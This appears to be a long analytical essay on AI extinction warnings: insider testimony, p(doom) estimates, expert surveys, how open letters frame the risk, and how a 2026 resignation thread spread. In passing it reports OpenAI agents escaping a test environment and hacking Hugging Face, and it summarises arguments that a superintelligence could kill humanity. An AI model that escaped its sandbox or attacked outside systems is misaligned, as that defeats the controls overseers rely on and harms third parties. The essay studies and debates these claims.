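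Insiders also know what their colleagues say in private. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear elsewhere. If that is right, an audience that relies on official statements will underestimate how worried people in the industry are. In videos collected by Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, other employees said that laboratories celebrated the people who build new models more than those who urge caution. Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, had found the company increasingly divided into separate groups and harder to influence.

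Coxon and Campbell are witnesses on all of these matters, but when they or their colleagues forecast extinction, they go beyond what they have witnessed. The science writer Philip Ball focuses on this weakness in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). He recalls that when CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, Coxon pointed to an incident in July, when OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ball objects that anybody could have told that story and that it contained no "inside knowledge".

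The objection is fair, and it also means that people outside OpenAI can judge the incident. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who attributes the breach to poor security: the engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Someone more worried than Mitchell could reply that engineers will keep making mistakes, and that a more capable system would take greater advantage of them.

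Ball's article also makes the broader claim that working in the industry makes people less reliable as commentators. In a second article, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball writes that technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding, and now seem to believe it themselves. Ball quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who is troubled by "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

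The sociologists O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) write in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that earlier studies of technology suggest the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step away. They advise readers to be sceptical of anyone with a financial or political stake. Some insiders do sound uncertain. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an engineer who works on alignment at OpenAI, said it was "anybody's guess" whether AI would cure cancer, take every job or perhaps kill everyone.

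The financial argument is weaker for Coxon, who gave up the job, and Ball accepts that both Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. Selection is probably a better reason for doubt. People who already fear AI are more likely than others to seek work on alignment, so a laboratory's safety team will contain many worried people whatever the models are like. Their worry is then partly a reason they joined rather than something they discovered there. Selection also affects the teams that make the models more powerful, which optimists have a reason to join.

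A statement signed by people across many teams is less open to this doubt. In July 2026, two months before Coxon resigned, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), among them Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They saw a "real risk" that automated AI research would speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing it. The statement does not mention extinction, so it is good evidence that many insiders worry about control but not that they share Hubinger's estimate.

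Insiders and pioneers can be expanding experts too. After Coxon's resignation, the US senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC's *Newsnight* that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves were saying this, and cited Hinton's Nobel Prize. Ball replies that Hinton also makes claims about consciousness that exasperate cognitive scientists. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, has predicted that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, which Ball says dismays drug developers just as much. Hassabis has some authority on biology, having won a Nobel Prize for predicting the structure of proteins, but getting a drug through trials and to patients takes different expertise. The objection to relying on a scientist's fame in another field therefore applies to optimistic predictions about AI as well as to warnings of extinction.

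### The famous voices and the field

Journalists often ask well-known figures for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects the following estimates.

| Person | Known as | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | neural-network pioneer | below 0.01% |
| Vitalik Buterin | co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum | 10% |
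| Geoffrey Hinton | neural-network pioneer | 10–20% |
| Yoshua Bengio | neural-network pioneer | 20% |
| Dario Amodei | chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Elon Musk | head of Tesla and SpaceX | 10–30% |
| Paul Christiano | alignment researcher | 46% |
| Holden Karnofsky | co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell | 50% |
| Dan Hendrycks | director of the Center for AI Safety | above 80% |
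| Eliezer Yudkowsky | founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | above 95% |
| Roman Yampolskiy | computer scientist working on AI safety | 99.9% |

LeCun, Hinton and Bengio shared a Turing Award for closely related work, yet Bengio's estimate of the risk is at least 2,000 times LeCun's. Experts in neural networks evidently can disagree widely about the risk. Musk, the best-known outsider on the list, gives an estimate close to Hinton's and Bengio's.

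The figures are less comparable than they look in a table, because some people mean extinction, others include a permanent loss of control, and many give no date. The estimates of September 2026 have the same problem. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent without a time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Neel Nanda of DeepMind gave at least 10 per cent, which he called "ridiculously high". Christiano gave no new number but spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

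People easily drop the dates and conditions when they repeat someone else's estimate. Shendruk (2026) complains in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that Hubinger's percentage sounds scientific but has no data behind it. She then gives the deadline as 2030, although Hubinger wrote "within the next decade".

Surveys include researchers whom journalists would not call. Müller and Bostrom's early survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, already existed when Hawking and Musk spoke out in 2014. It polled several groups, including the 100 most-cited AI researchers. The median respondent expected an even chance of human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the most-cited group. The most-cited scientists gave an average probability of 8 per cent to an "existential catastrophe", as Muehlhauser reported at the time, and 40 per cent to an outcome that was good on balance. The physicists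 and entrepreneurs of 2014 were therefore raising a possibility that AI scientists had not ruled out, but they made it far more prominent than the scientists' answers would suggest.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the best-known survey, in which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey dates from October 2023. One question asked how likely they thought it was that future progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it disempowered in a way just as lasting and severe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version of the question, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents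 gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" is above the median, but a large minority of the field had given a figure of 10 per cent or more three years earlier. His claim is still stronger than theirs, because he allowed only a decade and the survey question set no deadline. Irving's and Williams's estimates are well above even the mean, and LeCun's is far below the median.

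Critics doubt that the 2023 numbers mean much. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that the questions presuppose an existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues add that AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, focuses on such risks and treated researchers as though they had privileged knowledge of the future. AI Impacts replied in its *FAQ* that every respondent answered two questions about outcomes like extinction, drawn from four versions. The median was 5 per cent for most versions and 10 per cent for one.

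This makes it unlikely that one unlucky phrase produced the result. It does not fully answer Dietterich, because every version directs attention to a catastrophe and asks for its probability. The form of the answer can also matter. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 and got a median of 5 per cent. When it asked for the chance as one in some number, the median changed by a factor of 750,000. People with no settled estimate may pick a small round percentage.

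In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers a survey that did not ask for probabilities. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 who answered it, only 3 per cent named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. In the survey as a whole, 87 per cent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. O'Donovan's team said in Tech Brew (2025) that the field's range of views was being "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people".

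Their result is compatible with that of Grace and colleagues, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. The 3 per cent figure is also narrow, since it leaves out a further 4 per cent of answers that concerned alignment and control. Neither survey is certain to represent the field exactly. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but that includes everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 responses they analysed amount to 4.3 per cent of the people they invited. They also collected the answers before the release of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

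Estimates of the risk depend as much on who answers as on what they are asked. In February 2026, 59 people at an invitation-only meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The audience at a public Harvard event on the subject answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey before the event began, and their median was between 40 and 60 per cent. Both groups had chosen to spend time on the risk, and the Harvard question also asked about AI development that continued "unimpeded". Journalists looking for an expert on AI extinction are likely to find someone from such a group.

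Other recent studies cover risks beyond extinction. MIT Sloan describes a Delphi study, in which experts typically answer in rounds and see the group's responses in between. The 272 participants put catastrophic risks from AI far above standard thresholds for tolerable risk, but their examples include hacking and biological weapons, which could be catastrophic without killing everyone.

There is still no current figure for the whole field. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) puts the 2023 question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and their answers varied much less than those of human experts. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because the models learned from much of the same writing and may be repeating estimates from it. The study's human comparison still comes from the 1,321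 researchers who answered in October 2023.

Researchers may well have become more worried since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. But a researcher might want that because of job losses, cyberattacks or the concentration of power, and still think extinction very unlikely.

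## How the warnings are worded

Unlike survey respondents, who all answer the same question, people who write public warnings choose whether to mention extinction, whom to hold responsible and what to ask for. Communication researchers call a way of presenting an issue a frame.

Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, argued in 1993 that a frame can define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. A single sentence can do several of these things at once, and a text may leave some of them out, so that readers have to supply them. Two reports about a car killing a child at a junction can both be accurate even if one describes a reckless driver who belongs in prison and the other describes a badly designed junction that the council should rebuild.

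### Four texts

Four of the best-known warnings since the release of ChatGPT differ in every part of their framing. The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. Yudkowsky and Soares, two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* followed on 22 October 2025.

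| | Pause letter | 22-word statement | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | "Profound risks", from propaganda to loss of control | A risk of extinction | The death of everyone on Earth | Many harms, from economic obsolescence to extinction |
| Cause | Laboratories racing each other | AI, without further explanation | Training methods that nobody understands well enough | Companies that aim to build superintelligence |
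| Judgement | Unelected technology leaders should not decide this | As worthy of attention as pandemics and nuclear war | Building it is reckless, whoever does it | Nobody should build it without scientific and public agreement |
| Remedy | A pause of at least six months | None specified | A treaty to stop the research | A prohibition until two conditions are met |

The pause letter does not mention extinction. It comes closest in a question about whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Its other questions concern propaganda, jobs and loss of control, so people with different worries could sign. By early May 2023 it had 27,565 signatures, including those of Bengio, Russell, Musk and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the institute's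 staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and others, and that the remaining signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. The institute accepted that some of them did not fully agree with it.

The proposed remedy was much narrower than the list of worries. The letter called for laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, and for governments to step in if the laboratories refused. It did not define "more powerful", and the institute later suggested measuring the computation used in training. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that few people at the leading laboratories signed.

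Some researchers whose work the letter cited rejected the letter. Its first footnote lists a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others on the dangers of large language models. In a reply quoted by Garibay-Petersen and colleagues, they urged people to focus on the "very real and very present exploitative practices" of AI companies instead of imaginary digital minds.

The 22-word statement avoids most of these disputes because it gives no probability, date or mechanism and assigns no blame. Someone could sign it whether they put the risk at one in a thousand or one in two. It calls for making the reduction of this risk "a global priority", alongside work on dangers like nuclear war and pandemics, but signing committed a company to no specific action. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed, as did Hinton, Bengio and Bill Gates, but no leader of Meta did.

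The statement was deliberately brief. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that a long menu of policies "dilutes the message". He called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. The center also wanted to create "common knowledge", meaning that worried people would learn that others were worried too, and that everyone would know this. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing the sentence, expressed the hope of moving existential risk further into the Overton window, the range of ideas people can raise without seeming extreme.

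Yudkowsky and Soares hedge much less. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) sets out their reasoning. Engineers make a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs are good, rather than designing it line by line, and nobody can tell from the numbers how the system will behave in new conditions. Evolution gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, but humans then invented sucralose, which is sweet but supplies no energy. A superintelligence might likewise want something its makers never intended. Like Bostrom and Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to kill people as a side effect, just as people clear orangutans' forests without bearing the animals any ill will.

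The book calls for an international treaty to monitor most advanced computer chips and stop any research that could lead to superintelligence. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a proposed agreement of this kind in fifteen articles. The agreement would prohibit any training that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and require monitoring above 10²².

Endorsing the book did not commit people to everything it claims, and their own wording varies in strength. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House security official, wrote that superhuman AI "would almost certainly lead to global human annihilation". Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, recommended the book as an account of risks that advanced AI "could pose".

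The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and until the public clearly supports it. Extinction appears only in an introductory paragraph above the statement, at the end of a list that begins with economic obsolescence and includes lost liberties and threats to national security. The signatories were politically very mixed and included Hinton and Bengio, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. By July 2026, the statement had 71,390 signatures.

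Even supporters of the superintelligence statement disagreed about what it asked for. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) called it a ban, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called it a moratorium. Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures, although the press release that quotes him is titled *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin).

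The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that nobody would want to sign the policy needed to enforce the statement's prohibition on superintelligence, because it would require a global body with enormous power. Max Tegmark replied that people were right to call for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reports the exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, sides with Tegmark. But Ball has identified a gap, since the statement does not explain who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

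### Pandemics and nuclear war

Comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war conveys the scale of the risk without giving a number. Strictly, the 22-word statement compares only priorities, so a signatory could consider extinction by AI far less likely than nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made a claim about the size of the risk in its headline, which put the "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had signed the statement, not the headline. In the terms of the social amplification framework, the Center amplified its own message on the day it came out.

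The comparison also suggests how to respond. A week earlier, three OpenAI executives had proposed an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. MIRI modelled the first article of its agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the press release, Hendrycks pointed out that countries had managed to cooperate on the risk of nuclear war, and that few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19.

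Comparing AI to nuclear weapons can help people imagine how bad a disaster would be, but it is poor evidence of how likely one is. People also know what an atomic bomb does. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) discusses the 1983 film *The Day After*, which helped to turn public opinion against nuclear weapons. Its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, but no one has comparable memories of AI. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, adds that nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, whereas the forerunners of superintelligence have mostly been fairly harmless chat assistants. Yudkowsky and Soares point to differences that make AI look worse, such as a bomb's inability to copy or improve itself.

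### What "10 per cent" means

Two people who both say "10 per cent" may disagree widely, even though a percentage looks more exact than a comparison. Anna might mean a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years, while Ben means a 10 per cent chance of either extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100.

To compare them, we can convert each figure into a yearly risk, assuming for simplicity that it stays constant. If the total risk over *n* years is *p*, the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*). Anna's is about 1.05 per cent and Ben's is about 0.14 per cent, so hers is more than seven times as high. If Anna's yearly risk continued until 2100, the total would reach 54 per cent.

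An estimate also depends on which outcomes it counts. If half of Ben's 10 per cent consists of futures in which people survive under the control of machines, his figure for extinction is only 5 per cent. Anna's 54 per cent and Ben's 5 per cent then refer to the same event and date, and the two clearly disagree.

We also need to know what each figure is based on. Anna may have meant 10 per cent if someone builds a superintelligence within the decade. If she thinks there is an even chance of that, and no danger otherwise, her overall estimate is 5 per cent. A figure derived from a model of AI progress should change when the model turns out to be wrong, but it is hard to know what would change a hunch. Assuming a constant yearly risk is unrealistic, since people who fear superintelligence usually expect most of the danger around the time it arrives. Still, nobody could compare the figures without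 knowing the date, outcome and basis for each.

In a review of research on existential risk from AI, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) found that academic papers use such figures a great deal. They searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science in September 2024 and got 233 results. Removing duplicates and reading the abstracts left 110 papers, and closer reading left 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each of these to see how it defined AI, how it dealt with time and probability, and what social and material conditions it took into account.

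The numbers in these papers often refer to different events. Several cite an expert survey that gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2061. Another paper puts the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks, at 5 per cent within the next few years. Neither figure estimates the chance of extinction. A third paper argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100.

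Bareis and colleagues argue that such calculations make speculation look objective and turn authors into "experts" on the future. They also think that a number implies a duty to act. If a paper claims that some measure would cut the risk by a given amount, failing to take it looks irresponsible. This is a good criticism of bare percentages, but the alternative is often a phrase that is even harder to check, such as "a significant chance", which Russell used in defending the Statement on Superintelligence. Critics can at least dispute a number that comes with a date, an outcome and a basis.

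Campaigners can also exaggerate poll findings. The Future of Life Institute's poll found that 5 per cent of Americans supported the status quo of unregulated development. In Hardin's press release, Tegmark turned this into "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But someone who wants more regulation, or has no opinion, may not object to superintelligence. In the same poll, 64 per cent thought its development should wait until scientists agree that it is safe.

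The exact probability of extinction hardly matters to some readers. Kraus, for example, thinks Yudkowsky and Soares have not proved their case but still considers even a small chance arguably too high.

### Deadlines

The pause letter specified how long the pause should last but gave no date for the danger. It quoted OpenAI's view that "at some point" it might be important to have independent reviews before training new systems, and added, "That point is now." The 22-word statement gives no date. The Statement on Superintelligence mentions "the coming decade", but as the period in which companies hope to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think someone will build it unless they are stopped, but decline to forecast when.

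A deadline creates urgency and lets people check whether the speaker was right. In a January 2024 article cited by Garibay-Petersen and colleagues, Dario Amodei expected human-level AI in two to three years, so his forecast expires at the start of 2027. A call for action by a short deadline can do lasting damage if no action follows. Mowshowitz welcomed the pause letter in 2023 but later decided he had been wrong. He writes that opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI, including people who never wanted a pause.

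Some of the papers in the review by Bareis and colleagues describe advanced AI as arriving suddenly. One treats AGI as perhaps only a "momentary flash" before superintelligence. In another, Yudkowsky suggests that clear signs of AGI may appear only in the last two years before it arrives. The reviewers argue that this makes readers feel they have little time to act. If Yudkowsky is right, waiting for clear signs would leave very little time to respond. But critics cannot test in advance for a danger that gives no early signs.

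### Minds that want things

The pause letter refers to "digital minds", and Yudkowsky and Soares's book to "an alien mechanical mind". Writers use such language to describe either how a system behaves or what it feels. Yudkowsky and Soares use it to describe behavior. They describe the chess program Stockfish as "wanting" to win because it defends its pieces and sets traps, whether or not it feels anything.

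Many of the papers that Bareis and colleagues read also associate loss of control with consciousness, sentience or moral feeling. One predicts that AI will develop motives as it becomes aware of its "own mortality". The reviewers object that these authors usually assume machines will become conscious, although philosophers and neuroscientists have disputed the idea for decades. The objection is a serious problem for those papers but not for the book, because a system could pursue a harmful goal without being conscious.

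Garibay-Petersen and colleagues have a different objection, which applies to both senses. They argue that describing AI as an agent that escapes control draws attention away from the people who build it. They quote the political theorist Lucia Rafanelli, who says that a job applicant rejected by a sexist AI system is subject to the power of those who wrote the code and those who chose to use it. The pause letter partly avoids this fault because it blames laboratories for the race, but the 22-word statement refers only to "AI".

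Their technical argument is now less convincing than their point about responsibility, which does not depend on how capable AI systems are. They considered it an exaggeration to ascribe agency to AI, citing weaknesses of GPT-4 such as its poor results on programming problems published after its training. Much more capable systems have since replaced GPT-4.

Bareis and colleagues also found that almost none of the papers discuss the chips, data centres, investment or politics on which AI development depends. One exception is a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that physical limits and diminishing returns from research would slow any runaway growth in machine intelligence. The reviewers conclude that scenarios of out-of-control AI are closer to "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have, than to plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise.

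The evidence does not support such a strong conclusion. A paper that ignores the supply of chips has a gap in its argument, but the gap does not show that the supply will run short. The review also does not count how many papers use each device, and gives only expressions such as "many" and "a considerable proportion". Its search terms included "rogue AI" and "human extinction", which would favour dramatic papers, and it covered only articles in English. The reviewers acknowledge that the two databases do not cover all scholarly views and that critics seem to publish elsewhere. Because they left out books, blogs and open letters, their findings do not show how common these devices are in the warnings that most people encounter.

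### One certain future

Garibay-Petersen and colleagues studied 31 texts for general readers, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release. They found four themes: comparisons between human and machine intelligence, the agency of machines, the economics of AI, and time.

Their main criticism is that enthusiasts, who expect AI to save humanity, and catastrophists, who expect it to destroy humanity, both describe events as moving rapidly towards a single outcome. The researchers think such talk harms democracy because citizens have little to decide if only one future is possible. Calls for urgent action make matters worse, because democratic decisions are slow. The researchers cite the writer Elaine Scarry, who observed that in an emergency people assume they can either think or act, and so stop thinking. Decisions then pass to whoever seems best placed to respond, which may be the technology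 companies themselves.

Some critics object to the word "humanity", and give the 22-word statement as an example. They say the word suggests that AI affects everyone equally, when some people are much more likely than others to lose their jobs or suffer discrimination. Their objection is right about jobs, but extinction would affect everyone.

The study shows how influential people wrote about AI, but it did not ask readers whether they felt they had fewer choices. The criticism also only partly fits *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "if" in the title is deliberate, as AI Frontiers notes, and the last part of the book recalls that people dealt with the Cold War and the damage to the ozone layer. The book calls on governments to make a choice. It rules out a future in which someone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods and people survive.

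Kraus thinks they have not justified that certainty. In his view, nobody knows how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong ones would actually defeat humanity, or how the world will change before superintelligence arrives. For example, companies might use weaker AI systems to make stronger ones safe. A sympathetic reviewer in *Book Review* agrees with the title but would put "probably" before "dies".

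Yudkowsky and Soares soften the central claim of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, when they write for governments. The book's website carries their companion draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. In its preamble, the signing states declare themselves "alarmed by the prospect" that everyone will die, and convinced that the treaty would "reduce the chance" of extinction. A government could sign that without believing that extinction is certain.

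### Risks without a track record

Critics who call these warnings speculative often want evidence from experience. Defenders can reply that no risk of human extinction could meet that demand. If only past frequencies counted as evidence, such as an insurer's records of house fires, everyone would have to ignore such a risk until it was too late.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue from how AI works. They distinguish "hard calls", such as when superintelligence will arrive or what strategy it will use, from "easy calls" about how things will end. They compare this to a human playing chess against the engine Stockfish, where it is hard to predict Stockfish's moves but easy to predict that it will win.

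The reply does show that a warning can be reasonable without a precedent. But the chess example is less helpful than it looks, because people's confidence in Stockfish rests partly on a past frequency, the enormous number of games that chess programs have already won. A better example is the fear that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. That was unprecedented too, but physicists could use a well-tested theory to calculate whether it would happen. No comparable theory predicts what goals a superintelligence would have.

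The lack of a track record makes it hard to justify either very high estimates or confident estimates of nearly zero. Yudkowsky once told a *New York Times* columnist that the columnist had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI, and Kraus calls such confidence premature.

### Jobs and children instead of extinction

Some people who take the risk of extinction seriously think campaigners should talk about something else. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that AI could cause human extinction and want public pressure for laws that would reduce the danger, but they argue that the warnings have attracted publicity without producing a mass movement. They suggest this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they have inferred these reasons from research on other subjects.

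They also tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025, just before the Statement on Superintelligence came out. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and so saw every message about three times. For each question, they picked the most and the least compelling message as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Having to choose prevented people from rating every message highly.

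Jobs came first and children second, with little difference between the three messages about children. Existential risk came last overall. The paper's abstract states that it did worst "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Mental health scored low largely because of one unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real.

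This is useful evidence about which subjects Americans found most compelling, but the method only ranks messages against each other, so one theme had to come last even if all six moved people. Respondents also only stated a preference and did not sign or write anything. In focus groups, people cared about their jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, often treating retraining as their own responsibility. Three messages cannot represent every way of talking about extinction, and the test took place almost a year before the warnings of September 2026.

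Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws prompted by nearer harms will protect against larger ones. After a teenager's suicide, for instance, legislators might require companies to test models before release, submit to independent audits and protect whistleblowers, all of which could also help with catastrophic risks. The researchers compare this to how worries about air quality, wildlife and energy came together as environmental policy. They admit that politicians might instead settle for age limits on chatbots.

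The main practical drawback of leaving extinction out of warnings is that politicians could stop at measures that don't address it. An age limit on AI use does nothing about a dangerous system inside a laboratory, and neither does retraining for people who lose their jobs. Voters who have heard only about jobs and children would have little reason to object.

Hendrycks wanted the 22-word statement because many researchers were privately worried but assumed that few others were. If campaigners now talk only about jobs, that assumption could return. Audiences who later learn what the campaigners really feared may also feel misled and trust them less.

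Campaigners disagree about which approach is more persuasive, and each side tends to think it is the one that suits its own temperament. Alexander observes in *Book Review* that moderates think caution keeps them on good terms with industry and government, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully tested messages and might respond to a blunt one. The test by Trippenbach and colleagues suggests that warnings about nearer harms work better on a general audience, but it did not cover the officials and scientists whom the 22-word statement was also meant to reach.

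The Statement on Superintelligence is a compromise that lists economic and political harms first but still mentions extinction. It attracted an unusually broad group of signatories, though the people who recruited them, or two more years of experience with AI, may explain that as much as the order of the harms does.

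## How a warning spreads

How far a warning spreads depends on more than its wording. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, from Anthropic's safeguards team, resigned in February 2026. Both gave much the same message as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned on 8 September 2026, but far fewer people noticed. Coxon's warning is a good one to trace step by step because the original text survives and many of the repetitions have a time stamp and a view count.

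### Seven posts

Coxon announced his departure from Anthropic in a seven-post thread on X. In the first post, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. In the second, he predicted systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power. In the third, he claimed that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

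In the fourth and fifth posts, Coxon explained why these people carry on. He wrote that those at Anthropic understand the stakes but trust nobody else to act responsibly, so they try to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should start. In the sixth post, he was "optimistic about the potential for coordination". He thought incidents like the attack on Hugging Face had made it more feasible for US laboratories to agree on a slower pace, though preventing a global race might take a "temporary ban on improving model capabilities". In the last post, he urged researchers at the laboratories to consider calling for different conditions.

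The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his thread, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about why the thread spread. The next day, Coxon said he had left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, Axios reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He could therefore answer claims that the warning was marketing by saying that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation.

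### The first five days

Anthropic's Evan Hubinger endorsed the warning 83 minutes after Coxon posted it. The third post, which Hubinger quoted, reported what other people believed and gave no probability. Hubinger gave his own probability, above 10 per cent, and moved the deadline from "the end of the decade", about 2030, to "within the next decade", which means 2036. Shendruk's column gave a chance of more than 10 per cent by 2030, a claim neither man made, which combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline.

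The news site The Next Web published *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) within eight hours of the thread. Hubinger had written that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". The article quoted this correctly but then wrote that Anthropic "is not on a path to finding one", which left out "clearly" and turned Hubinger's doubt into a flat denial.

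Other laboratory staff broadened the claim. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". A colleague who had worked at Google DeepMind wrote that her peers commonly felt the same, and Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, said many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Coxon had worked only at OpenAI and Anthropic, so these two posts added evidence about a third company. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" without giving a number.

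Jason Wolfe of OpenAI responded to Hubinger rather than to Coxon. He said he did not know his own probability of "literal extinction" but saw several ways AI could go badly for humanity. Zeteo nevertheless listed him among nine experts, and its headline attributed the warning "It Could Kill Us All Very Soon" to all of them.

Television brought the warning to people who do not use X. On the evening of 9 September, Coxon told Anderson Cooper on CNN that he was less afraid of what current models can do than of AI being used to make itself more intelligent. This explained to viewers how the danger could arise, which the first and third posts had barely done.

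Geoffrey Hinton was on the BBC's *Newsnight* the same day. The interviewer asked him about Hubinger's estimate, so his answer added his standing but not an independent estimate. Two outlets reported that answer differently. Zeteo reported that Hinton called a 10 per cent chance of extinction a reasonable estimate. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Why the latest AI warning is hitting differently*, gave a longer version that supports the figure much less, in which Hinton would not call it unreasonable but cautioned that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

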